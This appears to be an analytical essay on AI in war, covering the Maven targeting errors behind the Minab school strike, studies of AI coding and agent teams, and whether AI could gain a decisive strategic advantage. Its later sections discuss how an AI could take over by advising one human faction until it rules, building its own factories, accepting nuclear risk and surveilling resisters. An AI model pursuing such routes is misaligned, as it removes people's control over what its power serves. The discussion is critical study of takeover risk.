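Two Tomahawk missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The fullest public account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that relies on unnamed officials, including some involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. The Pentagon has not released the inquiry's report and planned to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

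The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and an image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. At least one American analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

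As Hayek would have expected, only someone low in the organisation knew the important fact. Maven could combine well over a hundred sources and still miss a correction that nobody had entered in any of them.

In February 2026 staff entered the site into Maven along with other possible targets, and Maven recommended it for the first day. Preparing such a list used to take hours, but most of the work now took several minutes. The administration wanted an overwhelming attack, which left little time to finish checking the targets.

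Some Central Command staff expected Maven to warn them about old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that no evidence shows its software was to blame. Even if both statements are accurate, the arrangement was dangerous because each side had reason to think the other was checking the data. Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to reject it, which suggests the missing check was technically possible.

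Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm also didn't review the school, partly because commanders had left the team out of the planning. Such human checks weren't compulsory but had become routine. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for this work by about 90%, and Central Command's had gone from ten people to one.

The cut mattered more because there were so many targets. At ten minutes per target, one person would need 167 hours, or about four working weeks, to review 1,000 targets. Ten people would need about 17 hours each. Nobody knows whether a review would have caught this mistake, but one person could not have reviewed the whole list in time.

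It is also unclear what images the targeting staff saw. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that they used seven-year-old satellite imagery, which did not show the school. But an image from 2019 should have shown the walls and the playground. Perhaps the image was older than reported, or too coarse, or somebody misread it. New images would solve the first two problems, but would not prevent a misreading.

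United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime and said the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up this kind of error. If one target file in 1,000 is badly wrong, a campaign will produce about one such disaster if it strikes 1,300 targets and about 13 if it strikes 13,000. Faster targeting therefore requires a lower error rate to keep the number of mistakes the same.

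### Military objectives and political aims

Admiral Cooper said that the United States had met its military objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to project power and threaten the region. But Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Turse (2026) reports in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives* that Trump had achieved none of his stated goals by June.

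Cooper and his critics could both be right, because they are using different standards. Destroying half of Iran's launchers would certainly "degrade" its forces, but a country needs only a few launchers, boats or mines to frighten tanker crews. The attacks on shipping in November are evidence that Iran could still threaten the region, whatever its losses.

Cooper also said in March that AI helped American leaders make smarter decisions "faster than the enemy can react". That advantage matters in a duel between a missile battery and an aircraft, but much less against an enemy that plans to wait. Iran appears to have expected high oil prices to put political pressure on Trump, a plan that did not require it to react within minutes or even weeks.

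Kurilla judged Maven by targeting efficiency, which made sense for developers because it gave them a result they could measure and improve every 90 days. But targeting efficiency doesn't show whether hitting more targets will make a government give in, and counting targets encouraged people to confuse the one with progress toward the other. American commanders in Vietnam had a similar difficulty when they counted sorties flown and shells fired.

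The war involved at least three separate failures, and each would need a different remedy. First, an old database entry misidentified the school, and a link between two systems might have corrected it. Second, the people and procedures that could have questioned the entry were missing or had too little time. More reviewers or a slower first day could have helped. Third, Trump failed to turn air strikes into a settlement that Iran would accept, and neither of those remedies would have shown him how. An accurate list of 13,000 military targets would have spared the children at Minab, but the Strait of Hormuz might still have been just as dangerous in December.

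Some critics also blame AI for the strategy. Marcus's *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations* argues that language models understand the world poorly, cope badly with new situations and flatter the people who use them. Marcus calls the piece a "hot take" and begins it with remarks he overheard from a diplomat. He also assumes that American leaders used AI to form their strategy. No public evidence shows that they asked a model whether to start the war or how to end it. If they didn't, the war's outcome is weak evidence of how well AI can advise on strategy. Flattery is a real danger in such advice, but it is also a danger in advice from the ambitious officials Tullock describes, who flatter their superiors.

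### Judging AI's contribution from one war

Nobody can know how many targets the Americans would have struck on the first day without Maven. They might have struck 300, or they might have reached 1,000 by assigning more staff and starting earlier. They also had Israel as a partner, overwhelming air power and years of files on Iranian sites. Both countries had fought Iran in June 2025, and that experience may have helped too.

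The disappointing outcome is weak evidence against AI. Suppose one person thinks Maven raised the chance of a quick victory from 20% to 40%, and another thinks it made no difference. The first puts the chance of no quick victory at 60%, and the second puts it at 80%, so an observer who initially considered the two views equally likely should now favour the second by only four to three. The war is stronger evidence that fast targeting does not guarantee victory, since a single counterexample refutes a guarantee.

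Minab is similarly hard to interpret. The crew of the *Vincennes* had no AI of this kind when they shot down an airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. An American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021 after a mistaken identification. To learn whether Maven makes such errors more or less likely, researchers would need to compare the number of mistakes per 1,000 strikes with and without it, and account for the staff cuts and rushed planning that happened at the same time.

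The Pentagon could find out more than outsiders can. The Marine Corps gave some units Maven a year before the others, so the two groups can be compared, although the early units may have differed in other ways. Central Command could also ask independent reviewers to re-examine a random sample of its targets in Iran and a sample from an earlier campaign. The samples would have to be large, because even if the reviewers checked 500 of the 13,000 targets and found no mistakes, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.6%, or 78 wrong strikes.

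## Civilian evidence on AI tools and on organisations of AI agents

Software companies keep a dated record of every change to their code, including who wrote it and who checked it. When AI speeds up coding, researchers can use these records to trace the effect through each later step. Outsiders can't trace the effects of AI this way in the American strikes on Iran.

### A company that tried to double its output

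In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of *pull requests* (batches of code changes submitted for review) each engineer completed per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

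The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Part of that rise came from company-wide changes, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among coworkers whose use had stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. The true effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start. Two other methods put the average gain at 14% and 18%. Neither result clearly rules out chance, but both methods may understate an effect that grows with practice.

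The extra pull requests seem to contain real work. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas changes would have become smaller if engineers had split them to hit the target. Developers gained only about 12% when they first used AI, and the rest came with months of experience. The average gain was much larger in code created since 2022 (44%) than in older code (12%, which could be due to chance). Armies depend on a lot of old software, so the figure for older code may be a better guide for them.

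Reviewers could not keep up. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The company coped mainly by letting more pull requests bypass human reviewers. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. People commented on about 21% of pull requests, down from 39%. In open-source software, which outsiders can help to write, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without explicit review.

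He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, so some of the lost review may have added little. However, this measure misses faults that take months to appear. A company can also reverse a bad change the next day, so it can accept less checking than an officer choosing targets for missiles.

### From more code to more finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of tools that complete lines of code, tools that edit code alongside the developer, and tools that work on a task alone.

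| Measure | Level after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 times |

Commits, a measure of coding activity, therefore rose by 180% and releases by 30%. This comparison somewhat exaggerates how much the gain shrinks between coding and release, because only the figure for commits includes an effect from tools that work alone. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* notes that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for these tools, which cannot release software. Without them, commits rose by 140%, still far more than releases.

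Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by how poorly code substitutes for human effort. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25, where zero would mean that neither input could replace the other at all. In a simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights, output is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3},$$

where $X$ is the amount of code, $H$ is the human effort spent on testing, combining and releasing it, and the exponents follow from the elasticity. Suppose that both inputs start at 1. Multiplying the code by 2.8 raises output by only 24%, and even unlimited code would raise it by no more than 26%. If the firm also doubled the human effort, output would reach about 2.3 times its original level.

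The number of new apps in four large marketplaces grew after mid-2025, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not. The extra apps may be poor, or customers may need time to find them. The study leaves out software that organisations write for themselves, which is what an army would mostly want.

Demirer advises firms to move people to the steps that hold up the rest, which should increase their gains. There is little evidence of firms benefiting from doing so. The closest example is the company in the pull-request study, which rebuilt its review process around AI. But the study has no similar company that kept the old process, so the gain from faster writing cannot be separated from the gain from lighter review.

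### The case for an organisation of AI agents

If human reviewers are the bottleneck, a firm could replace them with AI too, and eventually run whole departments with AI agents. Such an organisation might avoid many of the usual causes of bureaucratic failure. Copies of one model share the same training, so an improvement reaches all of them at once, whereas the American war contractors had to train supervisors in classes of ten. Agents don't compete for promotion, which Tullock saw as the motive for flattering reports, although training can still teach a model to flatter. Agents can also exchange full records of their work in seconds, whereas a tired officer would give a short summary.

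*Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an organisation of this kind that Microsoft Research built. The organisation has no manager. Each agent reads the user's goal in its original wording, claims a piece of work in a shared log, does it, tests it and merges it into the common code. Since nobody relays the instructions, the design avoids the layer-by-layer losses in Williamson's model.

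The researchers asked groups of agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to rebuild five large programs from scratch in six hours without internet access. On average, the programs built by one agent passed 19.3% of the tests, compared with 20.7% for eight agents, 26.5% for 32 and 28.8% for 128. For the document converter pandoc, one of the five, the share rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024.

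The agents also worked together in some of the ways that people in a good office do. When two of them claimed overlapping work on the video program FFmpeg, they discussed it by message, as their instructions encouraged, and one took on something else. On another program, several agents approved a contribution, but withdrew their approval after another agent found a case where it failed. The agent that wrote it fixed the fault, and the group reviewed it again. In the largest group, some agents specialised in merging other agents' work, although all had received the same instructions.

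Larger groups were faster but used far more agent time. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests by the half-hour check, while eight agents needed 90 minutes. The larger group used about five times as much agent time (64 agent-hours against 12) to reach that point in a third of the time, a trade-off an army might accept in a crisis.

These are the developers' own results, and they don't separate the effect of cooperation from that of extra computing, because 128 agents do far more work in six hours than one. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compared ways of using a large number of agents. Running several small teams separately and keeping the best result beat both a single big team and a collection of lone agents. The evidence on big teams is thin, with only one to five runs at each size above ten agents. Keeping the best result also requires a reliable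 way to recognise it. Programmers can run tests, but a military staff has no equally dependable way to choose among ten battle plans.

### Teams and single agents with the same budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave single AI agents and teams of agents the same computing budget. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task. In some teams a coordinator assigned the work, in some the agents debated as equals, and in others they worked without communicating. The study covered 260 combinations of model, structure and task.

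Teams did best at financial analysis, where the success rate rose from 34.9% for a single agent to 63.1% for a team with a coordinator, a relative gain of 81%. One agent could read company filings while another read the news. Teams did worst at planning in the game Minecraft, where every team structure reduced success by 39% to 70%. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team split looking up the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting among three agents, although the recipe took no time to find and every agent could already see the inventory. Across all six kinds of task, the average effect of using a team was close to zero.

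A newer product shows a similar pattern. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), written by the product's developer, reports that agent teams raised its small model's score by 10.2 points on a finance test, 6.7 on a science test and 3.5 on a test of office work. Some military staff work can be divided among agents, such as assessing separate reports from 40 units at the same time. Other work, such as planning to move those units over one bridge, involves a long chain of dependent steps.

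As a team grows, communication takes up a larger share of its effort. Kim and colleagues fitted an equation in which going from three agents to six nearly triples the number of reasoning turns. Their trials had small budgets, averaging 4,800 *tokens* (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), so even a few messages would use up much of the total. In the Microsoft experiment, by contrast, each new agent came with its own budget.

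Other studies also found that overhead can rise as teams grow. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agents building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent in teams of about eight. *Avalon-M1* (2026) found that as its organisations grew, they produced less code and more public messages per agent.

Kim and colleagues also suggest that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. If so, teams would become less useful as models improve. But *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that the relationship behind this rule is no longer statistically significant after accounting for correlation between results from the same test. It also lists several studies in which the benefit of teams shrank as models improved, and one in which the smallest models could not collaborate at all. Better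 models may therefore help agents work together while reducing the need for teams.

### When talking helps

Some reported gains from teams of AI agents disappear when a single agent gets more attempts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine studies, many of which compared a team with one quick answer from one agent. Teams beat the quick answer in 123 comparisons where the study also reported a single agent's result from several attempts. In 53 of these, the team did no better than the single agent with several attempts.

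In one of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, five copies of a model either debated or voted without discussion. Single answers were right 67.0% of the time, debates 71.5% and votes 74.7%. If the copies' mistakes had been unrelated and all the questions equally hard, voting would have reached about 80%. Shared training seems to lead the copies to make some of the same mistakes.

Debate can also talk an agent out of a correct answer. Suppose that each round corrects 20% of the wrong answers and spoils 10% of the right ones. If a fraction $p$ of the answers is right, one round changes it by

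$$0.2(1-p) - 0.1p.$$

The net change in accuracy is zero when two thirds of the answers are right. A team that starts at 50% improves to 55%, but one that starts at 80% falls to 76%. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves the general version, assuming that the rates of correction and error stay constant. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example from forecasting, in which criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view.

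When every agent has the same evidence, discussion cannot add information, though it may help the agents use what they have. Units in different places see different things, so a military system would have more to gain from sharing. But agents do not necessarily use separate evidence well. *PACE* reports a test that split the clues among agents, and their debates scored below random guessing among the four answers. The test used a single openly available model, and others may do better.

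### Which failures better models can fix

The best-known catalogue of these failures is by Cemri and colleagues (2025). According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they collected more than 1,600 records of agent teams working in seven software frameworks and identified 14 kinds of failure. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in a smaller set of about 200 records, poor specification of the task or the agents' roles accounted for 42% of failures, misalignment between agents for 37% and inadequate checking for 21%. These percentages are shares of the failures found, so they don't show how often teams fail.

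Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models would not be enough, because "even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically if the organization structure is flawed". *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that in an early version of their study, clearer roles and better coordination did not solve the problem either.

Many of the 14 failures could happen to an agent working alone. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) used the same catalogue to classify failures in its own AI investigation system. The most common were repeating a step (15.7%), acting against one's own stated reasoning (13.2%) and disobeying the task instructions (11.8%). Withholding information from another agent and ignoring its input together made up 2.7%. The catalogue counts acting against one's own reasoning as misalignment between agents, although an agent working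 alone can do it.

Better models should reduce these mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' tests, more capable models did better in every team structure. A more direct test would be to run 2025 and 2026 models on Cemri's tasks in the same frameworks and count the failures again.

Other failures come from dividing the work, and even excellent models would face them:

- **Lost context.** A model can take in only so much text at once, so a large team must compress what it knows into messages. Good organisation helps. Kim and colleagues found that single agents overlooked earlier information at rates of 16% to 25%, compared with 8% for teams with a coordinator.
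- **Duplicated work.** Agents working at the same time may not know what the others have begun. The same study puts the overlap at 41% to 50%, but defines it in one place as repeated subtasks and in another as similarity between agents' outputs, so the figure is hard to interpret. Microsoft's shared log let agents see and settle overlapping claims.
- **Errors passed on.** In another of the forecasting examples, later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier agents had found any real evidence. A shared log could make such errors worse, because one false entry can mislead every agent that reads it, and an enemy would have good reason to plant one.
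- **Conflicting aims.** Copies of a model may still work for different people. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes failures that arise only when agents have separate employers and private information. An act can be loyal to one employer and a failure for another. If the army and the air force each gave a copy of the same model orders to secure the most fuel, the copies would compete for it much as human officers do.

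In Kim and colleagues' study, teams whose AI agents did not communicate with each other failed on 63% of tasks, compared with 53% for single agents, or about 1.2 times as often. The 17-fold error amplification that the study reports for these teams is an estimate of the extra work that failures caused.

Checking reduces errors, but it takes time, and checking each agent separately isn't enough. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that accidents can arise from interactions even when every component works as designed. One agent might correctly send a convoy over a bridge at noon while another correctly schedules the bridge's repair for the same hour.

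### What people still direct

The leading AI laboratories have carried out the largest runs of research agents, and they report on their own work. In one run that *Avalon-M1* summarises, human researchers chose which version of a problem each group of agents received and moved agents from one problem to another. The researchers also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to carry insights between groups. People therefore still did much of the work of senior management.

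In the Microsoft experiment, people had less to do once it began, but they had already chosen the programs, set the time limit and written the procedure that every agent followed. None of the 1,024 agents had to decide whether pandoc was worth rebuilding, so the experiment is much better evidence about execution than about decision quality. A general must often choose the objective as well, and may not learn for months whether it was the right one.

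The human researchers' help may have been essential to the laboratory run, or they may have stepped in only because they were there. A second run without their help could show which. The laboratory also did not try the work with a single agent, so its account cannot show how much the agents gained from working as a group.

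## Whether better decisions could give a decisive advantage

The AI agents that rebuilt pandoc had no rival trying to stop them. The argument that better decisions could let one side dominate the others takes gains like theirs and adds several claims about war. It has four premises:

1. Large organisations waste much of their strength.
2. A superior decision-maker could recover most of what they waste.
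3. Gains in research, production, intelligence and operations multiply one another.
4. Rivals cannot copy or counter these gains in time.

The conclusion also requires the extra strength to be enough for the leader to impose its aims on everyone else.

### How large the gain would have to be

Modest improvements have a large combined effect if they multiply. Suppose an army builds 25% more missiles, gets a 25% larger share of them to its launchers in time, makes each one 25% more likely to get through, and picks targets worth 25% more. It would then do 2.4 times as much damage. Doubling all four would multiply the damage by 16.

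Gains from different activities don't multiply when one activity limits the rest. More missiles are useless to an army that has run out of worthwhile targets, a problem American commanders had in Iran. Demirer and colleagues estimated that in software, code is a very poor substitute for human effort. If four equally important military activities substituted for one another just as poorly, doubling three of them while the fourth stayed the same would raise the total by only 43%, whereas multiplying the gains would give an eightfold increase.

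Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" means complete world domination, so a small group would need a far larger gain than 16-fold. In Katja Grace's online reading group on his book, participants discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output. Another participant thought the requirement too strict, because the team would need to outmatch only the forces that could stop it, and might steal resources as well as produce them. Christiano thought a dominant firm was more likely to have its assets seized by governments than to get away with stealing theirs.

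He did agree with Bostrom that a very fast jump in capability could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised everyone else. Without such a jump, he saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies.

### Three conquests by small forces

Some small forces have beaten empires without any such jump. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three cases from the early 1500s. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men in 1519 and captured the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took the emperor hostage at a meeting. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, and by 1513 he had seized a chain of ports that controlled much of the Indian Ocean's trade.

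Kokotajlo argues that the invaders' technology was better but not overwhelmingly so. Their guns took about two minutes to reload, many Spaniards exchanged metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, and some of Afonso's enemies had more cannon than he did. He suspects that skill in strategy and diplomacy, learned from experience, explains the rest of their success. The Portuguese had spent a century capturing ports around Africa, and Pizarro could imitate Cortés.

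In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he describes military takeover as a process of persuading people to obey. A commander can start small and defeat rivals one at a time, because each victory brings allies for the next battle.

At the final assault on Tenochtitlan, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. His leadership may have helped him assemble an army roughly as large as the enemy's, but it did not enable a tiny force to beat a huge one in battle.

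Historians also question how much credit the Spaniards deserve. A reply to Kokotajlo's talk cites *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, by the historian Matthew Restall, on the rivalries among Mexico's peoples, who sought allies against the strongest local power. The Tlaxcalans could reasonably have thought they were using Cortés to defeat an old enemy, and they received favoured treatment afterwards. The reply adds that the Spaniards at first left most native rulers and tribute systems in place, and took a very long time to establish direct control.

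Another objection is that disease helped the conquerors. Smallpox killed many people on all sides in Mexico, and Pizarro arrived during a plague and a civil war. Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests might need a time of chaos, then withdrew it after reading three long histories. His best evidence is Afonso, who had no help from plague or civil war. But Afonso wanted only to hold ports, so his case doesn't show that an empire could be conquered without an epidemic.

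*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* dismisses Cortés as an outlier. Kokotajlo replies that he didn't select a few successes from many failures, since the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. He guesses that six to twelve other expeditions wandered around, found little and starved. But three campaigns by neighbouring kingdoms within 30 years are not independent tests, because the invaders shared much of their technology and experience.

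Pizarro's success also depended on how well the Inca hierarchy worked. For months he gave orders through the captive emperor, and people carried them out. The empire might have been harder to conquer if its officials had been less obedient.

Kokotajlo thinks an AI could follow a similar path by advising one human faction against another and gradually becoming the real ruler. It would need no robot army at the start, so a shortage of factories wouldn't stop it. It would need divided opponents and a faction willing to trust it. That trust may be harder to win today, because possible allies can read how the Spaniards later broke their treaties.

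### Opponents who adapt and defend

Weisiger expects AI to bring real military gains but doubts they would be decisive. His first reason is that opponents learn to be unpredictable. Suppose an attacker can take either a northern or a southern road, and succeeds only if the enemy is guarding the other one. If the enemy chooses by tossing a coin, even a perfectly intelligent attacker fails half the time. If the enemy guards the northern road 60% of the time, an attacker who notices will go south and succeed 60% of the time.

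Intelligence is therefore most useful against predictable people. An enemy can take that advantage away by deciding with a coin flip, but this hides only the enemy's intentions. An AI that can see the enemy's troops move, or find a third road, can still do better.

Weisiger also warns that a military AI could have blind spots that enemies could exploit, as one model did in Payne's simulated crises. In a human-led army, officers with different habits may notice such a blind spot, but copies of one model would probably all share it.

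Weisiger writes that, against an army that uses the methods Biddle describes, "all the intelligence in the world cannot reason around a well-prepared defense". AI might find the route through the defences with the fewest losses, but those losses would still be heavy. Defenders can use AI too, and he expects it to make well-supplied positions even harder to take.

A human-led army loses soldiers in such an attack. An AI with its own factories could lose mainly machines, and it might accept losses that no elected government would. But if it lost three machines for every enemy machine it destroyed, it would need to build more than three times as many as the enemy to outlast it.

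### Factories and time

When people still run the factories, AI advice does little to relieve equipment shortages such as the American missile shortage in the Iran war. Weisiger expects heavy losses partly because any weapon that gives one side an advantage becomes the other side's main target.

An AI that ran mines, power stations and factories might escape this limit. Suppose its production starts at 1% of its rival's and doubles every year while the rival's stays the same. The AI would catch up in about 6.6 years, or in less than seven months if its production doubled every month. If the rival learned to grow at the same rate, the AI would never catch up.

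Nobody knows what the doubling time would be, because nobody has run an economy this way. Ore, electricity and machine tools would limit how fast it could grow. Factories are also hard to hide and easy to bomb, so the AI would need either protection from a government or enough time before anyone recognised the danger.

Weisiger thinks AI would most plausibly outperform people at cyberattacks, and a successful attack could stop a rival's factories without bombs. But he notes that no AI can reliably reach computers disconnected from outside networks. Russia has also had strong reasons to disable Ukraine by cyberattack since 2022 and hasn't managed to do so.

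### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons would let a weaker state inflict terrible damage even after losing every conventional battle. Weisiger argues that these weapons are easier to hide than to find, and easier to launch than to stop. If a country has 100 launchers and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all of them is 37%. At 99.9% per launcher it is 90%, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance that at least one survives to retaliate.

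The launchers' chances of survival may not be independent, though. A way to track every submarine at once could make them all vulnerable, and a mistake in the tracking system could save them all.

Human leaders would probably refuse a one-in-ten chance of losing their cities, but an AI in charge of its own forces might take that risk. A member of Grace's reading group, drawing on Bostrom's point about risk aversion, suggested that the United States would probably refuse an even bet between ruling the world and being destroyed, but that a less risk-averse AI might accept it. Whether an AI would take such risks depends on its goals as well as its intelligence.

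Even a nuclear monopoly might not be decisive. Another member suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities in 1945, when it alone had atomic weapons. A third replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing huge territories and most of its manufacturing in 1941–42, and would probably have overrun the rest of Europe. Nobody can test either claim, but Weisiger observes that nuclear powers have often struggled against opponents without nuclear weapons.

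### Control after victory

Winning battles does not make a population obey. Weisiger doubts that even the best AI-written message could persuade people to act against their core interests. If people suspect a message is AI propaganda, they may distrust even honest offers and resist harder.

Occupation also requires many people. Military planners often use a rule of thumb of 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants. Occupying a country of 90 million would therefore require 1.8 million, more than the entire active-duty American military. Local cooperation can greatly reduce the number. In 1861 there was only about one Briton in India for every 2,000 Indians, because Indians did most of the soldiering and administration.

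A human-led army with AI would still have to find enough people to serve as guards or win the population's cooperation. An AI that built its own machines might also build the guards, and could use surveillance to find people organising resistance before they became dangerous. Its makers' rivals would have good reason to fear such a system even if it won nobody's loyalty.

Weisiger's argument works best if the winner wants a functioning country with a friendly government. An AI that didn't need people's taxes or labour might only have to stop them from interfering with it. That is much easier than governing them well, but it could leave them much worse off.

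### Judgement and the institutions behind AI

In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) distinguish *prediction*, which fills in missing information from data, from *judgement*, which determines how much different outcomes are worth. Recognising a missile launcher in a photograph is prediction, but deciding whether to destroy it when civilians are nearby also needs judgement. They expect human judgement to become more valuable as prediction gets easier, just as people want more butter when bread gets cheaper.

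They sort military work by how much data it has and how difficult its judgements are.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines do well, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as when a weapon misidentifies its target |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People do better, as in strategy and command |

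This suggests that AI can most easily recover losses in supply depots and offices, where the civilian management studies also apply best. An enemy can then try to move the war towards problems with less data and harder judgements. If targeting software learns to recognise launchers, the enemy can disguise them, hide them among civilians or attack the public's belief that the war is just.

Leaders who can define their goals precisely in advance might centralise command, because machines would carry out one decision as intended in thousands of cases. This would remove much of the control loss in Williamson's model. But Goldfarb and Lindsay think leaders can rarely define their goals that precisely in war, and they expect junior soldiers to need better judgement and enough technical skill to reprogram systems in the field.

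The argument dates from 2020, when nearly all impressive AI could be described as prediction. Language models now draft plans and choose between threats and concessions in simulated crises. This weakens the claim that machines cannot take part in difficult decisions, but a human government must still work out what it wants. An AI that directed its own army towards its own goals would avoid the delay this causes, but people would no longer decide what the army was for.

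In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Jon Lindsay applies the same economics to institutions. Replacing horses with cars required roads, petrol stations and repair shops, and AI similarly depends on organisations that collect data and keep systems working. A human-led army can draw on the organisations in its civilian economy. An AI that ran its own production would have to take over such organisations or build its own, and then protect them from an enemy.

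Lindsay also expects AI to play a larger role in espionage and subversion, which happen inside the institutions that rival states share. Those contests usually drag on without a clear winner, so they are unlikely to bring a quick victory. They do resemble the gradual takeover through human allies that Kokotajlo describes.

AI might help most with routine bureaucratic work. In *AI is a bureaucratic technology. So is fighting war*, Henry Farrell points out that the "modern system" of fighting relies on complex organisation to get people and equipment to the right place. Language models can summarise documents or partly automate the removal of secret sources from intelligence reports, so that allies can read the reports. This supports the premise that better decision-making tools can recover some of the loss from bureaucratic failure.

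Farrell also warns that errors can become part of the system. He cites +972 Magazine's account of Lavender, software that Israel used to choose people to attack in Gaza. According to the magazine's sources, officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each target, although they knew that the software was wrong in around 10% of cases. At that pace, one officer could approve attacks on 180 people in an hour, about 18 of them by mistake. Leaders who counted only approvals would think the organisation very efficient.

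### Chess with missing pieces

Chess offers a rare chance to measure how far skill can make up for fewer resources, because a stronger player can give *odds* by starting without some pieces. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal played such games against Stockfish 14, a program far stronger than any human. He estimated his own Elo rating at 1100 and Stockfish's at 3549. A player with a 400-point lead on the Elo scale is expected to score about 91%.

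When Stockfish played without its queen, titotal lost only one game in ten. He avoided complicated positions and exchanged pieces whenever he could, which made his extra queen count for more. When Stockfish played without its two bishops, he won about half of the handful of games they played. When it played without a rook, it won about 20 games in a row before he got a draw, and he needed roughly 30 more games to win one.

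He concluded that a large enough advantage in resources can defeat a vastly superior intelligence. That conclusion still holds, but Stockfish was a poor measure of how large the advantage must be. It chooses moves that would work against an excellent opponent, and its developers did not design it to recover from a missing queen. A player that expects human mistakes can instead set traps and keep the position complicated.

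Programmers have since built versions of another program, Leela Chess Zero, for such games. The Spectator's *Man and machine* reports that one of them, playing without a knight, beat the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura 14–2. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs these versions on his home computers, adds in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura drew a very fast match in which Leela had no queen, but lost when it had no rook. Kaufman also describes a tournament in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and a prize challenge in its *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

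| Leela's handicap | Human opponents | Time for each human | Leela's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Nakamura | Blitz (a few minutes) | 14 of 16 |
| A rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 9.5 of 14 |
| A rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 44.5 of 59 |
| A rook | 17 players with an average rating near 2166 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 22 of 31 |
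| A queen, in return for a knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 14 of 34 |

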